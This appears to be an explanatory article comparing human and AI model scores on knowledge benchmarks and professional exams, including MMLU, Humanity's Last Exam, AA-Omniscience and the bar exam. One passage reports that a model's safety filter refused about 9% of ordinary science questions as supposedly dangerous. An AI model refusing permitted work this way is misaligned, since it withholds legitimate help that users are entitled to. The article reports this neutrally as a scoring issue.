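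There is very little public record of how individuals score on MMLU itself. Mehran and Riley (2024), in *Are You Smarter Than An AI?*, turned some of its questions into an online quiz at a hackathon so that people could compare themselves with models. In *Are You Smarter Than an LLM?*, a blogger describes trying a similar quiz and losing to the model, but gives no score. One self-selected person's result is no evidence of how well the best person would do.

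### A mathematician and a classicist take Humanity's Last Exam

The mix of subjects matters even more on *Humanity's Last Exam*, which has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The fifty most common subjects include classics, chess and classical ballet. But mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, while the humanities and social sciences together make up 9%.

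A person who guessed every answer would score 5% at most, because only about 24% of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options each, and the rest need an exact answer. A mathematician who answered every mathematics question correctly and guessed the rest would score about 44%. A classicist who did the same in the humanities and social sciences would score less than 14%.

Neither would come close to a perfect score in practice. One of the sample math questions is about category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, and many good mathematicians who work on probability or number theory couldn't answer it. The classicist's 9% also includes questions on philosophy and art history. The next table uses lower guesses, with 5% for any subject a person knows essentially nothing about.

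| | Share of questions | Mathematician | Classicist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 41% | 40% | 5% | 25% |
| Computer science and AI | 10% | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| Physics | 9% | 15% | 5% | 25% |
| Engineering | 4% | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Humanities and social sciences | 9% | 5% | 25% | 15% |
| Biology, medicine, chemistry and other | 27% | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| Total | 100% | 22% | 7% | 21% |

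The guesses for individual fields could easily be wrong by a factor of two, since no published human results exist to check them against. Under these assumptions, though, the mathematician scores about three times as much as the classicist and slightly more than a generalist who knows something about everything. If biology/medicine, chemistry and "other" were separate groups and all eight groups counted equally, the generalist would lead with 19%, followed by the mathematician with 13% and the classicist with 7.5%. A high human score on this exam would therefore mostly reflect skill in mathematics, and the best single person is probably a mathematician or physicist with unusually wide interests.

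### What if the person could study, or use a search engine?

All these estimates are for people who answer from memory without preparing. A few months of study would raise their scores. But to get from 73% to 90% on MMLU, the generalist would also have to reach 90% in all 42 subjects outside their best fifteen. At 100 hours per subject, that would take 4,200 hours, or about two years of full-time work, and by the end they would have forgotten some of what they studied first. For some fields, 100 hours is also far too little. Hendrycks and colleagues mention an American legal encyclopedia, *Corpus Juris Secundum*, that has 164 volumes.

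If people are allowed to study first, the comparison is about how much a person can learn rather than how much anybody knows now. This is reasonable because a model also had to learn from text before it took the test. But somebody who studied the websites that MMLU's questions came from might just remember the answers. Their score after studying textbooks instead would give a better idea of what they had learned.

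A search engine would probably help even more on MMLU. Many of its questions ask for a fact or definition that a careful person could look up in a few minutes, and a search might even find the original question with its answer. A patient generalist with no time limit could perhaps get well above 90%. But that score would depend on how well the person finds and judges information, and much of the knowledge would come from the people who wrote the web pages, so a fair comparison would be with a model that can also search.

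Searching would help less on Humanity's Last Exam. Phan and colleagues looked for questions that models got right with a search tool but wrong without one, checked them by hand, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. The classicist could still look up unfamiliar terms in a question about category theory, but would need to learn a lot of mathematics before the explanations made sense.

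## How have language models scored on broad knowledge tests?

In 2020 the best language models answered slightly under half of MMLU's questions correctly. By late 2024 the best scored above 90%, and researchers were writing much harder tests. On one of these, Humanity's Last Exam, the leading score rose from under 10% in January 2025 to 59% in September 2026.

### MMLU scores from GPT-3 to o1

Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 in the same paper that introduced MMLU. Before each question, they showed the model five solved questions from the same subject, which later became the usual method. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%, while three smaller versions stayed close to the chance level of 25%. If the largest version guessed blindly whenever it couldn't answer a question, its score means it could answer about a quarter of them, roughly twice the share that the crowd workers could.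 Its scores also varied widely by subject, with 69% in US foreign policy but only 26% in college chemistry, close to chance.

Apart from GPT-3's, the scores in this table come from the developers' own reports.

| Model | Date | MMLU score | How it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 43.9% | One answer |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2021 | 60.0% | One answer |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | March 2022 | 67.5% | One answer |
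| Flan-PaLM (Google) | October 2022 | 75.2% | A vote among several reasoned answers |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 86.4% | One answer |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 83.7% | One answer |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 90.0% | A choice based on 32 reasoned answers |
| o1 (OpenAI) | September 2024 | About 92% | One answer after long reasoning |

Professional forecasters expected slower progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, one of MMLU's creators, commissioned forecasts of the best score models would reach. The central estimates were 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023, and Chinchilla beat both in March 2022. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as Gopher, but DeepMind trained it on more than four times as much text, which apparently helped a lot on a test of broad knowledge.

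### Why Gemini Ultra has two scores

Google announced Gemini Ultra as the first model to beat human experts on MMLU, which meant the estimated 89.8%. With the usual method, though, it scored 83.7%, less than GPT-4. The 90.0% came from a more elaborate procedure:

1. The model works through each question 32 times, writing out its reasoning and ending with an answer.
2. If enough of the 32 answers agree, the most common one counts.
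3. If they don't, the model's single most likely answer, given without written reasoning, counts instead.

With a threshold of 60%, for example, if 24 of the 32 attempts end in option B, the answer is B. If 12 end in C, 11 in A and the rest in B or D, no option reaches the threshold and the model answers directly. Google's researchers chose the real threshold on a separate set of questions.

According to Google's report, Gemini Ultra scored 84.0% with direct answers, 85.0% with a plain vote among 32 answers and 90.0% with the threshold added, so the threshold helped it more than the repetition did. GPT-4 rose from 84.2% to 87.3% under the same procedure, but the plain vote alone produced the whole gain. Gemini Ultra therefore outscored GPT-4 only when both used Google's full procedure. Within days, Microsoft researchers raised GPT-4's score to 90.1% with a more elaborate procedure of their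 own.

Giving a model several attempts at a question is not obviously unfair to people, who can also work through a question more than once. But the six-point gap between two ways of testing the same model is larger than the gaps between many models. The testing method became less important with o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before it answers, so it could score about 92% with a single attempt at each question.

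### When did models pass each human score?

GPT-3 passed the unspecialised score of 34.5% in 2020, so models have outscored MMLU's crowd workers for as long as the test has existed.

It is harder to say when models passed the best single person, because nobody knows that person's score. If it is between 70% and 85%, as guessed in the previous section, Flan-PaLM reached that range in October 2022 and GPT-4 exceeded it in March 2023. GPT-4 scored only 1.4 points above the top of the range, so someone slightly above the range could still have outscored it. A person would need to score above 92% to beat o1.

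The composite expert score is the most doubtful of the three. Gemini Ultra beat the 89.8% estimate by about a fifth of a point. That was effectively a tie, because on a test of 14,000 questions, the choice of questions alone gives a score near 90% a margin of error of about half a point. o1's lead of more than two points is too large to be explained by the choice of questions, but the expert figure is partly guesswork, and modest errors in the guesses could erase the lead. A composite of the best person in each subject would probably score higher than the estimate anyway.

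These dates are based on the scores as reported. Models may have seen some of the questions in training, and some of the official answers are wrong, as discussed in a later section.

### What replaced MMLU?

MMLU has been saturated since about 2024. Phan and colleagues said they made Humanity's Last Exam partly because models had passed 90% on MMLU, leaving too little room for scores to differ much between the best model and the rest.

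Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) made MMLU-Pro as a harder replacement for MMLU. They removed questions that most of a group of smaller models answered correctly, added questions that require more reasoning, and raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. The extra options make guessing less useful, so someone who knows half the answers and guesses the rest would average 55% with ten options, compared with 62.5% with four. The test has about 12,000 questions in 14 broad subjects. GPT-4o scored 72.6% on MMLU-Pro when it came out, compared with about 88% on MMLU.

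That difference lasted about a year and a half. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 90.1% on MMLU-Pro, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. With ten options per question, that corresponds to knowing about 89% of the answers and guessing the rest. In January 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, dropped MMLU-Pro and two other older tests from its overall index, the news site The Decoder reported.

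*SuperGPQA* (Du, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tests breadth instead, with 26,529 questions in 285 graduate-level disciplines, including neglected ones in agriculture and light industry. Nearly all the questions have ten options. No person can do well on a test this broad. Someone who scored 80% in twenty disciplines and 20% in the other 265 would average 24% if all disciplines counted equally. DeepSeek-R1, an open model from China, had the top score when the paper was published in February 2025, at 61.8%. The test was clearly not saturated in 2025, but models have improved a great deal since, so that score can't show whether it is saturated now.

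Other researchers have translated MMLU. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a machine translation into 26 languages. In 24 of them, including Welsh and Swahili, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 did in English. OpenAI later paid professional translators to produce versions in 14 languages, including Bengali, Japanese and Yoruba. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro averaged 91.8% on these versions, so the translated test is close to saturation too.

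Very few people could read the questions in all 14 languages. Still, a model that knows a fact in English and reads Yoruba well can answer the Yoruba question without knowing anything more about the subject, so high scores in many languages are mostly evidence of skill with languages. The translated questions also keep MMLU's Western focus. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) found that 28% of MMLU's questions depend on knowledge of a particular culture, and that 85% of those about geography concern North America or Europe. A test written from local exams, like the Korean KMMLU, better measures knowledge of other places.

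### How researchers built Humanity's Last Exam

Because models quickly caught up with each harder test, Phan and colleagues tested questions on models to decide which to include in Humanity's Last Exam. Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries wrote the exam, and most of them were researchers and professors. A $500,000 prize fund encouraged them to submit their best questions.

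Each question had to have one precise answer that others could check. It then went through the following steps:

1. The organisers gave the question to several leading models of late 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A question with a short written answer went forward only if every model failed. For multiple-choice questions, they allowed one model to be right, since it might have guessed.
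2. Reviewers with graduate degrees scored the surviving questions and suggested improvements.
3. The organisers and a smaller group of reviewers chose which questions to accept.
4. After publication, the organisers invited the public to report mistakes and removed easily searchable questions.

Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write questions the models couldn't answer, and about 13,000 questions advanced to human review. The final exam has 2,500 public questions, about one for every 28 attempts, and the organisers kept some others private.

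When Phan and colleagues tested models on the finished exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7% (about 68 questions), Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8.0% (200 questions). The organisers had thrown out questions that these same models could answer, but the models still got some right because their answers vary randomly. A model that gets a certain question right one time in ten will probably fail it during screening, and then has a one-in-ten chance of getting it right on the exam. Phan and colleagues therefore warn that small changes near zero are poor evidence of progress.

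The organisers also asked models to state their confidence in each answer. GPT-4o's calibration error, a measure of the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 89 percentage points, meaning it reported near certainty in answers that were almost always wrong. This exaggerates its usual overconfidence, because the organisers selected questions that models get wrong, and these include many trick questions that models answer incorrectly with high confidence. GPT-4o was never this overconfident on ordinary questions.

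### Why the first scores can't be compared with human ones

Keeping only the questions a model fails can make it look worse than a person who did equally well on the full set. Suppose a model and a professor can each answer 600 of 1,000 questions, and whether one can answer a question has nothing to do with whether the other can. If the test's designers remove the 600 questions the model can answer, the professor can answer 240 of the remaining 400, or 60%, and the model can answer none.

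The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam discarded questions that models could answer, but didn't filter the questions against a panel of humans in the same way. Discarding every question a human could answer would have left no exam, because each question's writer knew the answer. If the official answers are right, taking the best human answer to each question would therefore give a score of 100%. o1's score of 8% shows that it knew little of what about 1,000 specialists knew between them and models of 2024 did not. One of those specialists, taking the whole exam alone, might also have scored under 10%.

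Later models weren't used in the selection, so it affects them less. It still affects them somewhat, because they are trained on much the same text as earlier models and tend to share some of their gaps.

Selecting questions that earlier models failed also makes the level of the score rather arbitrary. A score of 59% on the hardest fifth of a collection is compatible with a very high score on all of it. If all 70,000 attempts were different questions, and a 2026 model could answer the 57,000 that earlier models had solved plus 59% of the other 13,000, it would score about 92% on the whole collection. This figure is an illustration, not an estimate, because contributors often reworded a question and tried again, and reviewers rejected most of the 13,000.

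### From 8% to 59%

Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. Some systems with tools did, while models without tools took longer. In July 2025, xAI reported that Grok 4 Heavy, which could search the web and run code, scored 50.7% on the text-only questions.

| Model | Date | Score without tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | January 2025 | 2.7% |
| o1 | January 2025 | 8.0% |
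| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 37.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 53% to 55.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 59.1% |

The figures for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro come from their developers, while those for Anthropic's Claude models come from independent tests. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 scored 59.1%, above the previous best of 55.5% by Fable 5.

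Fable 5 has two scores because of its safeguards. Anthropic built it to refuse requests that look dangerous, and an automatic filter can mistake ordinary science questions for dangerous ones. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam and scored 53%, a record at the time. If the refusals counted as wrong answers, the model was right on about 58% of the questions it answered. Anthropic also offers a setting that passes refused questions to an older Claude model, which probably explains most of the difference between 53% and 55.5%. The setting can matter far more on a pure science test. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93% with it and 56% without it.

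A score with this setting comes from two models working together. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis found that older models produced about 4% of the text across all its tests, so they can't account for much of the 59.1%.

The previous section's guess for a strong mathematician was about 22%. Doubling that, or assuming a perfect score in mathematics, gives about 44%, and Fable 5.1 scored 15 points higher still. No human total exists for this exam, and the organisers picked its questions to defeat models, but it seems very likely that the best models now outscore every individual on it. GPT-5 had probably passed most people's totals by August 2025, but its three-point lead over a rough guess of 22% is too small to show that it had passed the best person's.

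### HLE-Diamond and the gap between reasoning and knowledge

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, which organised the original exam, have since produced HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' guide to its methods, lists 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions in the set. Models answer in their own words without tools, and another model checks each answer against the official one.

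Artificial Analysis (2026) published these scores on 27 October, when it replaced the original set with the new one. All three models ran at their highest effort setting, which lets them reason the longest.

| Model | Reasoning | Knowledge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78% | 50% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 60% |

Refining the exam didn't make it much easier, at least for Fable 5.1, which scored 59.1% on the original and 60% on HLE-Diamond. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, 31 points behind the leader. It was only 12 points behind on the company's overall index, which also covers coding and office work. Very hard academic questions therefore separate leading models better than most tests do, and HLE-Diamond is far from saturated.

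Each half has 500 questions, which gives its score a margin of error of about four points, so the gap between reasoning and knowledge is much too large to be chance. One likely reason for the gap is that a model with enough time can work out the answer to a reasoning question, but nobody can deduce an obscure fact they never learned. This doesn't mean that models are worse at knowledge than at reasoning in general, because the two halves may not be equally hard and there are no human scores to show whether people would have the same gap.

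The 58% is the more relevant number for the breadth of a model's knowledge. It still reflects a very wide range of knowledge, since the exam's questions were meant to cover things that only specialists in their fields know. But Opus 5.5 did not correctly answer the other 42%, and at least one person could answer each of those questions.

Newer models have overtaken these results. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on HLE-Diamond and GPT-6.2 Astra second. It gives no percentages, but both models rank above Opus 5.5, so they should have scored 68% or higher.

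### What happens when wrong answers cost points?

None of the tests so far deducts points for a wrong answer, so a model should always guess. In most real uses of knowledge, a confident mistake can do more harm than admitting ignorance. Artificial Analysis designed AA-Omniscience to measure both a model's knowledge and whether it can recognize the limits of that knowledge. The current version has 3,000 private questions, none of them multiple-choice, in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined field of science, engineering and mathematics.

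A model gets one point for a correct answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for a partial answer or for declining to answer. The total, scaled so that it runs from −100 to 100, is the net score. If a model thinks its answer has a chance p of being right, answering brings an expected

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1 points.

This is positive only if p is more than one half, so to get the best net score, a model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong and otherwise say that it doesn't know. Doing this well requires good calibration.

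Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the test, also reports a hallucination rate. A hallucination here is a wrong answer given where the model should have admitted ignorance. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get fully right. Writing A for accuracy and h for the hallucination rate, as fractions, the net score is

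100 × (A − h(1 − A)).

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not of all its answers. In November it was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. If Astra's accuracy is around two thirds, it gave wrong answers to about a fifth of all questions and declined to answer most of the remaining ones.

The trade-off can differ between models. On the results page, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy. The approximate figures below are calculated from the published ones using the formula.

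| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | About 58.5% | 68% |
| Wrong answers | About 4.5% | About 22% |
| Partial answers or none | About 37% | About 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | About 69% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but made almost five times as many mistakes. Gemini 4 Carbon left more than a third of the questions unanswered, and it would have got some of them right by guessing, so its lower accuracy does not show that it knows less. Accuracy on this test depends partly on how readily a model guesses, and it probably understates the knowledge of models that guess less.

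A low hallucination rate is no evidence of knowledge either, because a model can achieve one by declining to answer nearly every question. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion parameters.

Longer reasoning seems to add little to factual accuracy, at least near the top of the range. Fable 5.1 scored 68% at its highest effort setting and 67% at the next highest. Effort makes a big difference on the overall index, which includes many long practical tasks. Opus 5.5 scored 35 points on it at low effort and 58 at the highest. These results fit the pattern on HLE-Diamond, where leading models did worse on knowledge than on reasoning.

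### Progress on AA-Omniscience and differences between fields

When the test came out in November 2025, only three models had a net score above zero. All the others gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. A few months later, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 33, and in June 2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 40 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The leading score was 44 in the autumn, just before the company revised the test. Gemini 4 Carbon has since scored 54 on the revised version.

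That revision removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. Models scored an average of two points lower on the revised test, so the later scores are not inflated by an easier test. Accuracy has risen more slowly than the net score. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy earlier in 2026, at 57%, and the highest in October was 68%. In November Fable 5.2 took the lead in accuracy, with GPT-6.2 Astra second.

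No single model has been best at everything. At the launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and science. A composite of the best model in each field would therefore have beaten any one model. Artificial Analysis concluded that people who need reliable facts should choose a model for their field rather than rely on the overall ranking.

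There is no human score for AA-Omniscience, which penalizes wrong answers. A lawyer who knows no chemistry can get about a quarter of the chemistry questions on MMLU right by guessing, but should leave such questions blank on AA-Omniscience. If the six fields counted equally, a person who answered every question correctly in one field and left the rest blank would have a net score of 16.7, and no one knows all of medicine or all of law. Even a person who knew everything in three fields would score only 50, less than Gemini 4 Carbon's 54.

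## What do collections of professional and academic exams add?

Thousands of people take exams such as the American bar exam, and many exam organisers publish the distribution of scores. Researchers can then convert a model's score on the same exam into a percentile, the share of candidates who scored lower. MMLU has no percentiles because no group of people ever took the whole test.

The drawback is that a different group of people takes each exam. An average score in a biology olympiad semifinal would probably be excellent among ordinary biology students. Nobody takes the whole collection of exams, so an average of percentiles across them isn't a rank within any one group.

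### GPT-4's exam results in 2023

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists 34 results from exams, exam sections and sets of programming problems. They include the bar exam, 15 Advanced Placement (AP) exams for American high school students, and the theory papers for three levels of wine sommelier. The report gives a percentile for 26 of the 34 results.

OpenAI used recent official papers for some exams and practice papers from commercial study guides for others. For most multiple-choice sections, it found two papers, adjusted its method on one, and used the other once for the final score. Paid graders marked the essays that needed a judgement of writing quality, and OpenAI marked the other written answers using official guidelines. It then combined the section scores as closely as it could to the way the real exams do, and looked up the totals in published score distributions.

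| Exam | GPT-4's score | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| USA Biology Olympiad semifinal | 87 out of 150 | 99th–100th |
| Graduate Record Examination, verbal | 169 out of 170 | About 99th |
| SAT, reading and writing | 710 out of 800 | About 93rd |
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298 out of 400 | About 90th (disputed) |
| AP Biology | 5 out of 5 | 85th–100th |
| Graduate Record Examination, writing | 4 out of 6 | About 54th |
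| AP Calculus BC | 4 out of 5 | 43rd–59th |
| AP English Literature | 2 out of 5 | 8th–22nd |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 30 out of 150 | 6th–12th |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | Rating of 392 | Below 5th |

AP exams have only five grades, so each grade covers a range of percentiles. GPT-4 got a 5 in AP Biology, as do about 15% of candidates, and it could rank anywhere among them. GPT-4 was in the top tenth on five of the 26 exams going by the lower end of each range, and on 13 going by the upper end.

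GPT-4 did worst on contest problems and literary essays. It got 5 of 25 questions right on the AMC 10, the score expected from random guessing among five options. GPT-4 was the first model to score above the guessed range for the best single person on MMLU, but it still scored below the average candidate on several school-level exams.

### The dispute over the bar exam

The Uniform Bar Exam takes 12 hours over two days. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the rest from six essays and two practical tasks, such as drafting a legal memo. In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on official questions and gave it a final total of 297, a point below OpenAI's figure. The states that use the exam set pass marks between 260 and 273, so GPT-4 would have passed in all of them.

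The percentile is much less certain, because the body that designs the exam doesn't publish score distributions. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the 90th percentile figure was based on the scores of people who took the Illinois bar exam in February 2019. Most February candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July, and they tend to score lower. In the most recent Illinois exams at the time, 68% of July candidates passed, compared with 43% in February.

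Eric Martínez, then a doctoral candidate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked out where the same scores would rank in other groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th–48th | 69th | 15th |

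The last two rows are estimates. Martínez assumed that first-time candidates' scores follow a bell curve around their average of 287.6, and calculated the standard deviation from a pass rate:

standard deviation = (average − pass mark) / z

Here z is how many standard deviations below the average the pass mark must be for the known share of candidates to fail. The published percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 34 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is then 0.3 standard deviations above the average, which puts it ahead of 62% of first-time candidates. About 30% of first-time candidates would score below 270, the most common pass mark. Excluding them leaves 70 of every 100 candidates, and GPT-4 is ahead of 32 of those 70, or 46%.

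Martínez also doubted the score for the written part. Two of the study's authors, a law professor and a practising lawyer, marked GPT-4's essays by comparing them with good answers from real candidates. They didn't have the official marking guide or the training that bar graders receive. If they were nine points too generous, GPT-4's written work would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile among first-time candidates. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't reproduce the official process, but say they marked conservatively and that outside colleagues gave the sample answers the same or higher scores.

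Martínez replicated the multiple-choice score, averaging 75.6% over 50 runs compared with the original 75.7%. The wording of the request made more difference. GPT-4 scored 70.9% when Martínez simply asked it to answer each question, and 79.5% with detailed instructions and worked examples. Among first-time candidates, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles.

Katz and Bommarito told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile. They called it conservative because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and compared the model with candidates from before the pandemic, which may have set law students back. But this doesn't resolve the objection about February candidates, since the July figures Martínez used were also from before the pandemic. The 90th percentile is reasonable as GPT-4's rank in an unusually weak group. It probably ranked in the 60s among typical candidates,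 and it was about average among new lawyers.

The figure also changed as people repeated it. Oranje's *AI and the Bar Exam*, an article in the bar examiners' magazine, described the 90th percentile as a result on the multiple-choice part alone. Oranje was surprised and disappointed that GPT-4 didn't get a perfect score.

### Newer models against real candidates

Newer models have outscored the best human candidates on some exams. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) compares models with the official top scorers on four multiple-choice law exams in India, including one for admission to postgraduate law courses and two for judges in Delhi. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the average top score on all four, by 14 points on the admission exam and by 20 and 25 points on the judges' exams. For a single exam, this meets the strong definition of beating humans, although the top scorers on different exams were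 presumably different people.

The same study found the opposite on a written exam for lawyers who want to file cases in India's Supreme Court. Five graders each marked three papers by Gemini and three by human candidates, and all five gave the humans a higher total, with averages of 228 for the humans and 203 for Gemini. The gap was largest on court practice and procedure, but three of the five graders preferred Gemini's answers on the advocacy and ethics paper.

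In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) ran a mock version of Thailand's bar exam, which consists entirely of long written answers. Three qualified examiners wrote new questions, so no model could have seen them in training. They marked answers from 42 law students and eight models without knowing that any models had taken part. The best student scored 21 out of 30, and the best models scored 20. The eight models, some of them small, averaged 13.1, below the usual pass mark of 15.

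A one-point difference is too small to settle who was better. The exam had only three questions, and a different examiner marked each one. When all three examiners marked the same sample of answers, they disagreed about a few that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave those answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Different examiners could therefore have produced a different winner.

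Some models do well on written law exams. When researchers gave OpenAI's o3 eight law school exams, it got three A+ grades, and its lowest grade was a B, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Is Crushing Law School Exams*. The B was in administrative law, apparently because o3's training data didn't include a Supreme Court ruling that had overturned an important precedent. An earlier model's grades had ranged from B+ to D.

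In finance, model scores are very high, but there are no candidates' scores to compare them with, so the results can't show how many candidates would have scored higher. The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification has exams at three levels. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, tested models on 980 questions from mock papers. The best scores were 97.6% at Level I and 94.3% at Level II. At Level III they were 86.4% on multiple-choice questions and 92.0% on written ones. Six models passed all three levels by the researchers' standard. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025) explains that the CFA Institute keeps its pass marks secret, so that standard is an approximation.

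An older medical result shows how misleading a percentile can be when candidates have similar scores. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) reports on a yearly exam for American doctors training in plastic surgery. GPT-3.5 got 51% of the questions right, which put it in the 3rd percentile of 1,255 trainees. GPT-4 got 78% right, which put it in the 97th. The trainees' scores were so close together that a gain of 27 percentage points was enough to overtake almost all of them. But at the 97th percentile, GPT-4 still scored below more than 30 trainees.

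The change since 2023 is clearest in mathematics. GPT-4 scored no better than chance on the AMC 10, an early round of the American competitions that lead to the International Mathematical Olympiad. In July 2026, two AI systems got full marks at the Olympiad, under the same official grading as the human contestants, so the most a person can do is tie with them. *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)*, a 2026 forum post, calculates that about one American in eight million gets a perfect score there. That figure covers only one subject, and it probably makes the ability look rarer than it is, because many people who might have managed it never took up competitive mathematics.

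### Sets of certification exams

The largest collections of professional exams don't include distributions of human scores, and their questions are mostly practice material. *Professional Certification Benchmark Dataset* (Noever and Ciolino, 2023) covers 1,149 qualifications, from cloud computing and nursing to accountancy and wine. Noever and Ciolino took 5,197 questions for about 1,100 of the exams from ExamTopics, a website where people share practice questions. They used 940 artificial questions for the other 49, and didn't test any of the models on an official exam paper.

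The collection is very broad but has fewer than five practice questions per exam. Noever and Ciolino counted a score of 70% as a pass and reported that a GPT model passed about 39% of the exams. With four questions, passing means getting at least three right. Someone who guesses blindly among four options would pass about 5% of such exams, or 55 out of 1,100. Someone who knows half the answers and guesses the rest would pass 52% of the time, compared with about 7% on an exam of 100 questions. A pass on one of these short tests is therefore weak evidence that a model would pass the full exam. The average over thousands of questions is more reliable, but it can't be compared with any person's score.

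The multiple-choice format also leaves out skills that some qualifications require. Noever and Ciolino report that GPT-3.5 scored 100% on the test for a well-known qualification in offensive cybersecurity, but the real exam requires candidates to break into computers. The model also passed tests about wine and beer, although it can't taste either. A follow-up, *Evaluating AI Vocational Skills Through Professional Testing* (2023), adds more than forty tests for pilots and aircraft mechanics. Correct answers about engine repair don't show whether a model could do the repair.

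### Could one person reach the top tenth on ten exams?

Suppose someone takes ten exams in unrelated fields and tries to finish in the top tenth on all of them. If results on different exams were independent, the chance would be 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. With about eight billion people alive, we would expect fewer than one to succeed. If results were perfectly correlated, the same people would finish in the top tenth every time, so one person in ten would succeed.

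The truth lies between these extremes, because ability and hard work help with every exam, but each exam also requires knowledge that the others don't. The table gives rough odds if everyone prepared for all ten exams, scores followed a bell curve and every pair of exams had the same correlation. The middle three correlations are those used earlier to estimate the best possible MMLU score.

| Correlation between exams | Share of people in the top tenth on all ten |
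|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 billion |
| .19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| .38 | 1 in 2,500 |
| .5 | 1 in 600 |
| 1 | 1 in 10 |

Even with the weakest of the middle three correlations, about 80,000 people worldwide would reach the top tenth on ten exams, and with a correlation of .5, about 13 million would. By this arithmetic alone, such people would not be especially rare.

The unrealistic assumption is that everyone prepares for all ten. According to Katz and colleagues, most Americans need seven years of higher education, including three at law school, to sit the bar exam. Medical school takes another four years, and training as a plastic surgeon can take six more. CFA candidates need a degree and three years of experience in finance to use the title. Someone who used the same first degree for all three professions would need about 20 years to qualify. If the other seven fields took only three years each,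 the total would be 41 years, and a person who started at 18 would finish at 59.

Letting people sit the exams without the required training wouldn't help much, because most candidates learn the material during that training. A very fast learner could study only for the exams and save many years. But the top tenth of bar candidates have been to law school and taken revision courses, so someone dividing their time among ten professions would be competing with people who had worked on one subject for years.

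Some American students take ten or more AP exams, and their results could be used to measure how often the same person does very well in many school subjects. Professional exams have no comparable records because hardly anybody qualifies in more than two or three professions.

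## Do models score above specialists in their own fields?

In the invented physics and history test, the model had the highest total but scored below the physicist in physics and the historian in history. As of late 2026, specialists can no longer count on such a lead in their own fields. Models have outscored the average specialist on several biology tests, and an AI system beat general doctors by a wide margin on very hard medical cases. Specialists still lead on a recent test of long business advice. A study of 2025's models also found that specialists were much better than the models at judging which of their own answers to trust.

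### The average specialist, the best one and a group

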